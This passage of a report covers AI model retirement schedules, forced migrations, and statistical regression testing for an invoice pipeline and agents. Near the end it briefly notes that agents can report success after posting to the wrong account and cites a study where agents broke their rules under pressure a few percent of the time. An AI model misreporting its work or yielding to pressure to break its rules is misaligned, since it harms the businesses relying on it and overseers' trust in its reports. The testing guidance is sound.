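OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic announced five rounds of retirements in 2026, each 60 to 62 days ahead, which is close to its 60-day minimum. In 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months. Customers get an earlier hint from the tentative earliest retirement date that Anthropic lists for each model, usually a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026. The model was still available in December, but Anthropic could give 60 days' notice at any time.

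Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud. It normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. Microsoft says such a model's weights and API are fixed, and that security patches to the software running it "don't affect outputs". The serving experiments don't fully support that claim, since a new engine alone changed some of a model's decisions. A small patch might well change none, but customers can't check.

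For most Azure deployments, the customer chooses one of three settings: upgrade whenever Microsoft names a new default version, upgrade only when the current version retires, or never upgrade. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft doesn't upgrade deployments with reserved capacity, so customers have to migrate those themselves.

An automatic upgrade can be a large jump. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved Standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment anywhere before that day, so customers could test it in advance only on another deployment type. A company whose rules keep its data in one region might have had to test on invented invoices instead of real ones.

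### How long snapshots last

Each model's lifetime in the table runs from the date in its name to the shutdown date OpenAI listed for its API in November 2026. The last column gives the shutdown date on Azure, which Microsoft sets separately. Most of the Azure dates come from Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026.

| Snapshot | Notice from OpenAI | Shutdown on OpenAI's API | Lifetime there | Retirement on Azure |
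|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 31 March 2026 (Standard deployments) |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 14 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 February 2027 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 6 months | 1 April 2027 | 17 months | 15 May 2027 |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 6 months | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 18 March 2027 |

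Model lifetimes are getting shorter, but by less than the table suggests. Its list of shutdowns ends in April 2027, so a model released in March 2026 can appear in it only if that model is short-lived. GPT-5.4, released the same month as GPT-5.4 nano, had no shutdown date as of mid-November, so it should last at least 14 months if OpenAI gives it the full notice.

The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, one of the two versions that Chen and colleagues compared, stayed available for three years, until 26 March 2026. At the time of their study, OpenAI was offering only a few months. No Claude model that Anthropic retired in 2026 or is about to retire has lasted nearly as long. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, counting from the date in its name, and Claude Opus 4.5 will have lasted less than 15 months when Anthropic retires it on 22 January 2027.

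Azure has shortened its schedule too. Most OpenAI models released there up to November 2025 are scheduled to retire about 18 months after launch, but those released from December 2025 onwards are scheduled to retire after about 12 months. Microsoft allows for such exceptions in its policy and tells customers to look up each model.

The replacement a provider recommends may itself be shut down within months. When OpenAI shut down the March 2023 GPT-4, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. A team that waited until the last day to switch would have had eight and a half months on GPT-5, or less than ten on GPT-4.1, before having to move again. Developers who used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest had even less time on the replacement. OpenAI shut down that alias on 17 February 2026 and the recommended replacement, another alias, on 23 July.

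The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had started testing GPT-5.6 Sol early would have had to test GPT-6.1 Sol as well, or accept a model that would probably be retired sooner. Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, partly to avoid this problem, but that leaves customers less time to test the replacement.

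A team can sometimes gain time by switching to the same snapshot on another cloud. GPT-5 will be available on Azure for eight weeks after OpenAI closes it. But Azure's policy is to close a model to new customers 12 months after launch, and GPT-5 reached that point in August 2026. A team that first considered switching in November could do so only if its Azure subscription had already deployed that version.

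### The short notice for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini three months later. OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice for general-purpose models such as these. One poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

The policy was already in place at the time of the notice, because OpenAI's deprecations page contained the six-month promise in August. The three-month period for specialised variants doesn't seem to apply, because OpenAI's examples of those are chat, Codex and deep research models. OpenAI also gave users six months when it announced the closure of an older GPT-4o snapshot in April 2026.

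OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later, but said there were "no changes at this time" in the API, so the announcement gave developers no early warning. A safety or compliance reason would fit the exception in the policy, but it would have to cover four models at once and OpenAI hasn't given one, so the reason is unknown. Anyone relying on OpenAI's schedule would be safer planning for three months' notice, whatever the policy promises.

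Between August and November, OpenAI also changed its policy to give less notice before retiring image generation models, adding them to the group that gets only three months. On 10 November it gave three months' notice for GPT Image 2, although in June it had given six for older image models.

### Retired names that still work

In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a model that had been shut down as "completely turned off". In 2026, however, Google kept some retired model names working by redirecting their requests to newer models. It did this in March with Gemini 3 Pro, a preview model. On 8 October it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of either October change. Both retired Flash models were stable releases, the kind Google recommends for most production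 apps, and 3.7 Flash was only eight weeks old.

More of these changes followed, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements:

| Name in the request | Notice | Start of rerouting | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 29 days | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 29 days | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
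| gemini-4-argon | 14 days | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, so requests under that name will have reached the original model for nine weeks. The 2.5 models lasted far longer, but Google's statements about them were confusing. On 18 September it said they were "not deprecated" and would remain available "until further notice". Google gave notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

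Rerouting keeps a program running, but on a model its developers may never have tested. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. Google lists changes that can break existing code, including the removal of sampling settings such as temperature and of the option to write the opening of the model's answer. A request that uses neither might get a different model's answer with no error message, so developers may not notice the change.

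Even the Argon switch, which requires no code changes, can cause trouble. Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens for reasoning on complex tasks, and advises developers to review their output limits and timeouts. If the invoice program limits the tokens in each answer, longer reasoning could leave too few for the JSON.

Whether a request to a retired model should return an error or be redirected to a newer model depends on the job. A customer-service chatbot probably does less harm with a newer model than with none. For the invoice company, an error sends every invoice to the clerk, who will notice within the hour, while a redirected request can put an untested model's misreadings into the ledger. Together AI's redirects create the same risk with open-weight models.

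### Tools and settings that expire

OpenAI also withdrew some of the tools customers would use to prepare for a retirement. In June 2026 it announced that it would close its hosted evaluation service on 30 November, along with its stored prompts, which let developers keep a prompt on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by name. Existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, 17 days after the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the full closure was due 11 days before the shutdown of GPT-5. A team that kept its tests in the evaluation service had to move them while choosing a new model.

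OpenAI recommends copying stored prompts into the application's own code and moving evaluations to a tool called Promptfoo. Keeping prompts in the code also lets a team see every change to them next to the changes in the rest of the program.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI retires them from its API at the same time as the model they are based on, so a company that had trained GPT-4.1 on its own invoices would lose that version on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service stops accepting new jobs on 6 January, so the company couldn't then use it to train a replacement. Microsoft plans to keep existing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running on Azure until October 2027.

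A change to the API can also break requests to a model that hasn't been retired. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from version 2026-10-21 of its API. Under that version, a request that includes any of these settings fails for every Claude model. Under earlier versions, such requests fail only with the newer models, and only when the value isn't the default. A team that relies on temperature with an older Claude model therefore has to pin an earlier API version as well as the model snapshot.

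### When hosts withdraw open weights

Hosting services can retire open-weight models too. In *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, Snowflake announced that it would withdraw both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models from its data platform on 1 May 2026, less than nine months after their release. Any query that still named either model would fail.

A model's retirement date can depend on who hosts it. In June 2026, Microsoft's Azure catalogue offered two versions of gpt-oss-120b. The one served by Fireworks AI was due to retire on 1 July, while Microsoft's own had no retirement date. Most of the other models served by Fireworks, including several versions of Kimi and DeepSeek, were due to retire in July or August. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was due to retire on 13 June.

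None of these withdrawals affects a copy that someone has already downloaded. A customer who loses gpt-oss at one host can load the same weights on a rented server or find another host, although the new serving stack may change some answers. GPT-4o customers can't do this because OpenAI hasn't released the weights. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, but they have to ask the sales team. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point, but a business that needs one soon can't rely on that.

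Having the file is also not the same as being able to run it. The memory needed for the weights alone is roughly:

memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB of memory, or 11 graphics cards with 80 GB each. At 4 bits it needs about 200 GB, or three cards, but quantisation changes some of the answers. A 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 60 GB and fits on one card. These figures exclude memory for the text the model is processing. A team that hopes to fall back on its own copy should therefore check, before the host withdraws the model, that it has access to the hardware.

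### What teams do

Good survey data on pinning is scarce. Retirement dates are much better documented than how many teams pin a version, how many run open weights, or how long a forced migration takes. Providers could count the customers who stay on a snapshot until its last day, but they say little about it. OpenAI mentioned "declining usage" when it announced a group of retirements in September 2025. A year later, Google limited its 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to save capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows" as well as new applications. Evidently, enough customers had stayed on models more than a year old to affect Google's capacity planning.

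Developers' forums show some of the problems teams run into, but not how common they are. On OpenAI's forum, a general notice about the 2026 shutdowns had more than 8,000 views by November. In other threads, developers ask for a model that can replace GPT-5 mini at reading images, or for a "genuine behavioral replacement" for GPT-4.1. The second request is hard to meet because a newer model can score higher on every benchmark and still format its answers differently.

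Several threads are about shutdown notices. One developer had received an email about the shutdown of some speech models that weren't on the deprecations page, another asked whether GPT-5 mini had a different end date on Azure, and a third wanted OpenAI to provide shutdown dates through the API. By November the speech models were on the page, and the API had an optional field for the shutdown date. A team can have a program check that field every day, which is safer than relying on an email to whoever opened the account. On Azure, the program can't use the "Deprecated" label as a warning, because the API applies it only after a model has stopped working.

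A post on Google's developer forum describes a team that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro in production and tried to plan for their retirement, which it expected on 17 June 2026. The only successors it could find were previews. Google released a stable successor in the Flash line on 19 May, four weeks before that date. The next stable general-purpose Pro-class model took longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview in October, when Gemini 4 Argon came out. Google kept the 2.5 models until December, so the team would have lost nothing by waiting, although it couldn't have known that in the spring.

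Microsoft advises customers to give every production application a named model owner, a written upgrade policy and a tested fallback, and says a "set-and-forget" approach is not viable. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a company that sells the models, and it doesn't show what customers actually do.

Migration is probably hardest for teams with long-running agents. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post by Mozilla AI, explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a model's hidden reasoning to developers only in encrypted form. A developer can send it back to the same provider so the model can continue where it stopped, but can't read it or pass it to another company's model. A plain-text summary carries over the conclusions and some of the context, but the new model has to reconstruct the rest.

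The post cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the model kept its reasoning between turns and shortened its history automatically. An agent that depends on these features could lose part of that gain if it moved to an open-weight model without equivalents. The invoice pipeline would hardly be affected, since each scan is a separate request with no earlier reasoning to carry over. Mozilla AI has an interest in the problem because it is building an open-source product for managing models and agents.

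### The price of staying local

A pinned local model never forces a team to migrate, but the team gives up some capability and has to run the model itself. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best hosted ones on Raschka's index, and somewhat further by other estimates.

Open-weight models' lag of about three months matters less to a team that pins its models, because a pinned model falls behind whether it is hosted or local. Suppose a team adopts the best hosted model on its release day and keeps it for 16 months, the lifetime of GPT-5. By the end, the model is 16 months behind the newest one. An open-weight model adopted on the same day and kept for as long would be about 19 months behind. The extra three months matter most for tasks that only the newest models can do, which probably don't include reading a typical invoice.

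Hardware and staff can cost more than the capability gap, especially for a small company. Suppose the invoice company processes 10,000 invoices a month, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including reasoning. Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot, so the monthly bill would be:

30 × $1.50 + 20 × $7.50 = $195

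A day of a skilled engineer's time would probably cost more than that, even without the cost of buying or renting a graphics card. At a thousand times the volume, the hosted bill would be $195,000 a month, and running a model locally could save money even with several full-time staff.

A comparison of hosted and local models should also include the work of migration. If each forced migration takes m days of work and a hosted model lasts L months, migration takes an average of m / L days a month. A seven-day migration every 14 months averages half a day a month. A local server would save work only if maintaining it took less time than that, and the team would still have to retest the model after each security update or hardware change. If migration took 28 days, because the company had dozens of prompts or an auditor had to approve each change, the local server could take up to two days a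 month without adding work overall.

Teams running local models can at least choose when to do this work. The invoice company could avoid changing anything in the last week of its financial year. Teams using hosted models have to move before the retirement date, which is 11 December for GPT-5 and 14 January for GPT-4.1, on either side of many companies' year-end.

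## Testing a workflow before and after a model changes

A team replacing a model needs to know how the new one will handle its own inputs, which public benchmarks don't measure. The team can check with a *regression test*, a fixed set of cases that software engineers run before and after a change to see what got worse. In ordinary software, one failed case usually means a bug, but a language model gets some cases wrong before the change and different ones after it, so the team has to decide how many new failures to accept.

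### Early tests on OpenAI's models

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label online comments as toxic or not. They used two datasets and four prompts, and compared each model with every later one. The newer model was less accurate in 47 of the 80 comparisons, and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those 47.

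The 58.8% includes jumps that skip one or more releases. Between neighbouring releases, accuracy fell in half of the 32 combinations. Accuracy is also a weak measure for one of the datasets, because only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any of the models. But Ma and colleagues found similar results with F1, a measure on which such a program would do badly.

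The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the larger dataset fell 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose about four with a prompt that included two examples. Across all the comparisons, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, and most of the cases where overall accuracy rose still included some of these answers.

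The new errors also clustered. In the dataset of GitHub discussions, 90% of them were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the total. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring *slices*, or groups of similar cases. The invoice company could separately score credit notes, handwritten invoices and invoices from each large supplier. Ma and colleagues also recommend recording the prompt version with the model version.

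### What teams test and what monitoring misses

Few developers mention testing when they change models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved open-source applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 5,139 code changes that appeared to do this, 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in their descriptions, and 11% added a line of testing code. Some developers probably tested without saying so.

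Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. By then a team can't run the old model, so it needs outputs saved before the shutdown for comparison. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure. One program's error handling returned a fixed answer when the model was missing, so the program identified every breed as a golden retriever.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part framework. A *production contract* sets measurable rules for the model's output. A test suite groups cases by what could go wrong, such as formatting, security or billing. A *compatibility gate* blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold, even if the overall score rises. The invoice company's contract might require valid JSON every time, the right total on 98% of invoices and no duplicate payments.

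In a small trial of the framework, they gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, ran each prompt three to five times and checked much of the output by hand. The code for databases and logins was reliable, but the output for JSON tasks was not. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is just as good an explanation.

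They chose their thresholds by intuition and list finding better ones as an open problem. Even if all 25 cases in a test pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

Monitoring after launch also misses failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, because alerts for errors and slow responses catch those well. But such alerts show only that an answer arrived, so Bajaj recommends also tracking output length and similarity to earlier outputs.

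The 53% figure is a poor estimate of how often language-model failures go unnoticed. Many of the incidents come from court records, regulators and the press, and some, such as the errors in the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, did not involve a language model. Bajaj also decided alone which incidents were silent.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Tursio, a company whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries, built its prompts for GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that those prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. For example, it no longer sorted results by date for questions about a trend "over time" unless instructed to. After the team spelled out such rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

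Both perfect scores overstate performance. Tursio's developers had built the prompts and tests around GPT-4-32k, so a new model could only match its score or do worse. They then rewrote the prompts to fix known failures and scored them on the same tests. To prepare for later migrations, they added 110 questions based on customers' workloads, some of them worded more loosely.

The old prompt needed less work at Verint, which makes customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku. Verint rejected both gpt-oss models because neither could reliably produce the required XML, a structured text format. It chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement, although that model had similar trouble until Verint added examples to its prompt. Several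 other models did better than Claude 3 Haiku with the original prompt.

The team also tried tools that rewrite prompts automatically. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, one tool's prompts raised correctness by about seven to eight points on Verint's own questions. They brought no gain on HotpotQA, a public test set, even though the tool had tuned them on questions from that set. The new prompts also made the model decline to answer more often. A team that had used only one of these test sets would have reached a different conclusion about the prompts.

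Other studies of moving prompts between models also have mixed results:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied prompts tuned for one model to others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did the same with system prompts for 11 models on a test of logical inference. The effect was mostly neutral or negative, with an average loss of 1.4%.
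- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other five.
- *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not carry over even within one model family.

A prompt may usually still work on a new model but lose some of the benefit of tuning it for the old one, which would explain most of these results. It makes sense to test the old prompt first and rewrite only the parts that fail. *RETAIN* (2024) describes an early interactive tool that lets a developer start with the old model's prompt and refine it while comparing results.

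### Upgrading an open-weight model

Upgrading a pinned local model calls for the same tests. *The Moving Target* compared three successive releases each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, using 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, well above the roughly 2.2 points that chance alone would produce. Some changes were far larger. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%, while one of Gemma's fairness scores rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between its second and third generations.

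Model size explains little of this, since same-size upgrades still moved scores by 7.7 points on average. The test method may explain some of it, because the study limited answers to 64 tokens and may have cut off longer ones, especially as one of the three prompt styles asked for reasoning first. The study also covered only models of up to 12 billion parameters and used non-standard versions of four of the five tests. Its figures therefore can't predict how much an upgrade from one version of Kimi to the next would change the results on invoices.

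### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the invoice pipeline reads 94% of invoices correctly, and the company wants to detect a fall to 91%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (the *power*). If the old and new versions read different invoices, each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 0.03² ≈ 1,200

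The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single right-or-wrong result under each version. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many invoices.

The company can halve the number by giving both versions the same invoices. An invoice that both read correctly, or both misread, doesn't help to show which version is better. Suppose 5% of invoices go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. The number needed is then:

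n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.03² ≈ 610

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of this formula and recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible.

The usual way to analyse paired results is a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it for language models. For the invoice company, the results might look like this:

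| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 542 | 31 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 25 |

The versions disagree on 43 invoices. If neither is better, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 12 is about 0.005. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be luck. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a chance of 0.04.

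The direction of the changes matters more than their number. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical settings, 1.3% of the scores changed with no real loss of accuracy. One 8-bit setup changed 8.7% of the scores, also without a real loss, while another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. With about 20,000 cases, their test could detect a loss as small as 0.3 points on a larger model.

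A test of 50 invoices reliably catches only large drops in accuracy. A fall from 94% to 91% would produce, on average, 2.5 new errors and one new success. An exact two-sided McNemar test needs at least six new errors, even with no new successes, to give a significant result, so it would catch this fall less than 2% of the time. Accuracy would have to fall by about 15 points for the test to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it, even if no invoice improved. Fifty cases are still plenty for detecting a fault that affects most outputs, like the formatting marks that stopped GPT-4's code from running in 2023.

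Two versions may differ in accuracy even if a test finds no significant difference. If both score the same on 610 invoices and disagree on 7% of them, the true difference could still be about two percentage points in either direction. The company should decide before testing how large a fall in accuracy it can accept, and switch only if the results rule out a larger one.

The company can also check that its test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of a model with itself, which should find no difference. The earlier method it adapts also uses changes with a known effect, to make sure the test can detect them. The company could swap the day and month in 5% of its saved outputs and see whether its test detects the change.

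Many published comparisons lack such precautions. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant. It also introduces a Python library for paired comparisons.

### Repeats, related cases and unreliable graders

Running each case several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from differences between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeats can help a great deal. If differences between runs account for 0.03 of the 0.07 in the paired formula, then with five runs per invoice the company would need about 400 invoices instead of 610, but about 2,000 model calls per version. The extra calls are worthwhile if a clerk has to work out the right answer for each invoice by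 hand, since a call costs about 2 cents at the price in the earlier cost example.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

The sample-size formulas assume that the cases are independent, but invoices from one supplier share a layout and tend to fail together. In real evaluations with groups of related questions, Miller found that allowing for this made the margin of error up to three times as large. A common approximation multiplies the number of cases by:

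1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between results for invoices from the same supplier. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, the company would need about 1,700 invoices instead of 610. Using more suppliers and fewer invoices from each would reduce that number.

Code can check an invoice total against a known answer, but an email to a customer has no single right wording, so teams often use another model to grade it. Casey and colleagues compared automatic graders with people's judgements. On questions from the software company Verint, the best grader accepted about 90% of the answers that people considered right, but also 38% of those they considered wrong. A correctness measure from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, accepted 76% of the answers considered right and 69% of those considered wrong.

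Such a grader makes a fall in quality look smaller than it is:

measured change = true change × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

A true fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of about five points with Verint's best grader and less than one with the RAGAS measure. The team corrected for these errors statistically, but it had only 55 hand-checked answers from that question set to estimate them. Teams that use a model as a grader should also pin that model and its settings, because a change to the grader can look like a change in the workflow.

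### A procedure for the invoice pipeline

No one test catches every kind of fault, so the company needs several layers:

| Layer | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks on every output | Broken JSON, refusals, totals that don't add up | Wrong values that look plausible | Programming, and clerks' time on rejected invoices |
| Fixed set of about 600 invoices | Falls in accuracy of about three points or more | Smaller falls and new types of invoice | Labelling, then about $12 per version for each run |
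| Daily monitor | Sudden, widespread changes | Gradual changes and those limited to a few suppliers | About 60 cents a day for 30 invoices |
| Trial on live invoices | Problems with current invoices and connected software | Rare errors | Extra model calls and clerks' time |
| Fallback version | Nothing, but it keeps work moving | Errors that both versions make | Testing and maintaining a second model |

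A workflow's output can be valid JSON and still lack required content. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype built by Microsoft engineers to summarise shift logs. All its outputs were valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The engineers found that ordinary code could copy more than half of the fields from the log, so they left only the rest to the model. In a test on 15 invented logs, every output then had the required sections, even after a switch to another model. This was partly because code now fills an empty section with a note that nothing was found, so the result doesn't show that the summaries were accurate.

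The invoice company can apply the same idea by taking the supplier's bank details from its own records, never from the model's output. Its code can also reject an invoice number the company has already paid, compare the date and total with the purchase order, and check the stop reason and model name returned with each response.

**Fixed cases.** Most of the test set should be a random sample of past invoices, with extra examples of rare or risky types that the company scores separately. The company should save every output, along with the model, prompt and settings, so that it can still compare old and new outputs on the same invoices after the old model is gone. It should run the set before any change to the model, prompt, harness or serving software. If it tests 20 invoice types separately at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm, so after a bad result on one type, it should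 test more invoices of that type before rejecting the update.

Every morning, the pipeline can read the same 30 invoices from the fixed set and compare the results with earlier ones. The failure rate on live invoices provides another check at no extra cost. With 10,000 invoices a month, the pipeline reads about 333 a day. If 4% normally fail the code checks, about 13 go to the clerk. A rise to 8% would send about 27, nearly four standard deviations above normal. Either a model change or a batch from an unusual supplier could cause that rise, and the 30 fixed invoices help to show which. On endpoints that return log probabilities, one-token checks are cheaper and more sensitive. An alarm from any of these checks is a reason to rerun the full set.

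In a *shadow test*, the new version reads incoming invoices alongside the old one but can't post anything. The paired test uses only the invoices on which the two versions disagree, so clerks can skip the rest. Two days of traffic would provide more than 610 invoices, with perhaps 50 to check. This shows which version is better, but not how accurate either is, since both may make the same mistake on an invoice the clerks skip.

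The next step is a *canary release*, in which the new version handles a small share of the real work. At 5% of traffic, it would post about 230 invoices in two weeks, too few to detect a three-point fall but enough to reveal timeouts, a mismatch with the ledger software or a sharp rise in work for the clerks.

**Fallback.** If the hosted model fails, the clerk who normally handles 13 invoices a day can't take on all 333. The company therefore needs a second model, preferably from another provider or on its own machines, that has passed the same tests with its own prompt. Software that lets a program switch between models helps, but Kim found it already in place in only 3% of migrations, and 94% involved editing a model name in the source code. Switching quickly is of little use if the team hasn't tested the second model since last changing the prompt.

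### Testing an agent

Agents take more work to migrate. In Kim's data, the typical migration added 63 lines across five files for an application that used tools or agents, compared with six lines across two files for one that only sent prompts. Agents are also harder to test, because an agent can report success after posting an invoice to the wrong account. The company should run the agent on a copy of its ledger and mailbox, then check that the ledger has one entry for the invoice, with the right amount and account, and that the agent sent no unexpected emails.

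Tests should also check tool calls. A test might require the agent to look up the purchase order before posting, and forbid any change to a supplier's bank details. It shouldn't require one exact sequence of calls, since several may be acceptable. Some test jobs should pause for a few hours, because the 2026 bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

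A new model may also follow the agent's rules more or less strictly. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents running on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek after attempts to pressure them into breaking their rules. The agents followed their rules between 93.8% and 97.1% of the time, and changing the model changed that rate by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Because the agents still broke their rules some of the time, the program around the agent should block forbidden payments itself.

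Cost limits how many test runs a team can do. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point fall in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure is consistent with comparing the new version against a success rate already known to be 90%. If both versions had to be measured, each would need about 210 runs per scenario. Bhardwaj estimates that one full test of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents, at $5 to $15 per run. Simple agents cost far less to test, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227.

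*AgentAssay* reduces the number of runs with a *sequential test*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the agent used to succeed 90% of the time, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. The test keeps a running score:

- each failure adds ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ 0.69
- each success subtracts ln(0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.12

If the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real regression, it reports a regression when the score reaches 2.89 and a pass when the score drops to −2.25. Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a regression. If the budget runs out first, the test reports "inconclusive". In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method cut the number of runs by 78%.

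Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, based on features such as which tools it used. These detected a change 86% of the time in a comparison where pass-or-fail results never did. A changed fingerprint may be harmless, so it is a better reason to investigate an update than to block it. *AgentAssay* can also run some checks on recorded sessions at no extra cost. This works for testing new rules, but a recording of the old model can't show what a new one would do.

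### How test sets go stale

The company's fixed test set becomes less useful as suppliers change their layouts and new suppliers arrive. Bajaj lists a mismatch between test cases and real requests as one reason evaluations miss failures. The company could replace perhaps a fifth of the set every few months with a random sample of recent invoices, then run the current version on the new cases to get a fresh baseline. Random sampling matters because the invoices clerks correct are mostly those the code checks already catch.

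A test set also becomes less useful when developers tune prompts on it. Suppose they test ten prompts on 600 invoices, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 94%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would score about 95.5% by luck. The prompts would actually share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. The company should keep a second set that developers never see and use it only for the final decision. That set also loses some of its independence each time the company rejects a prompt based on its results and tries another.

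Trimming a test set saves money but can cause it to miss errors. Kübler and colleagues ran each of a test's 12,032 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and proposed dropping the 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of those whose scores changed under two kinds of quantisation. A trimmed set is therefore a sensible choice for testing a new engine or precision. It is riskier for a new model, because 63.8% of the new errors that Ma and colleagues found were on comments where the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.
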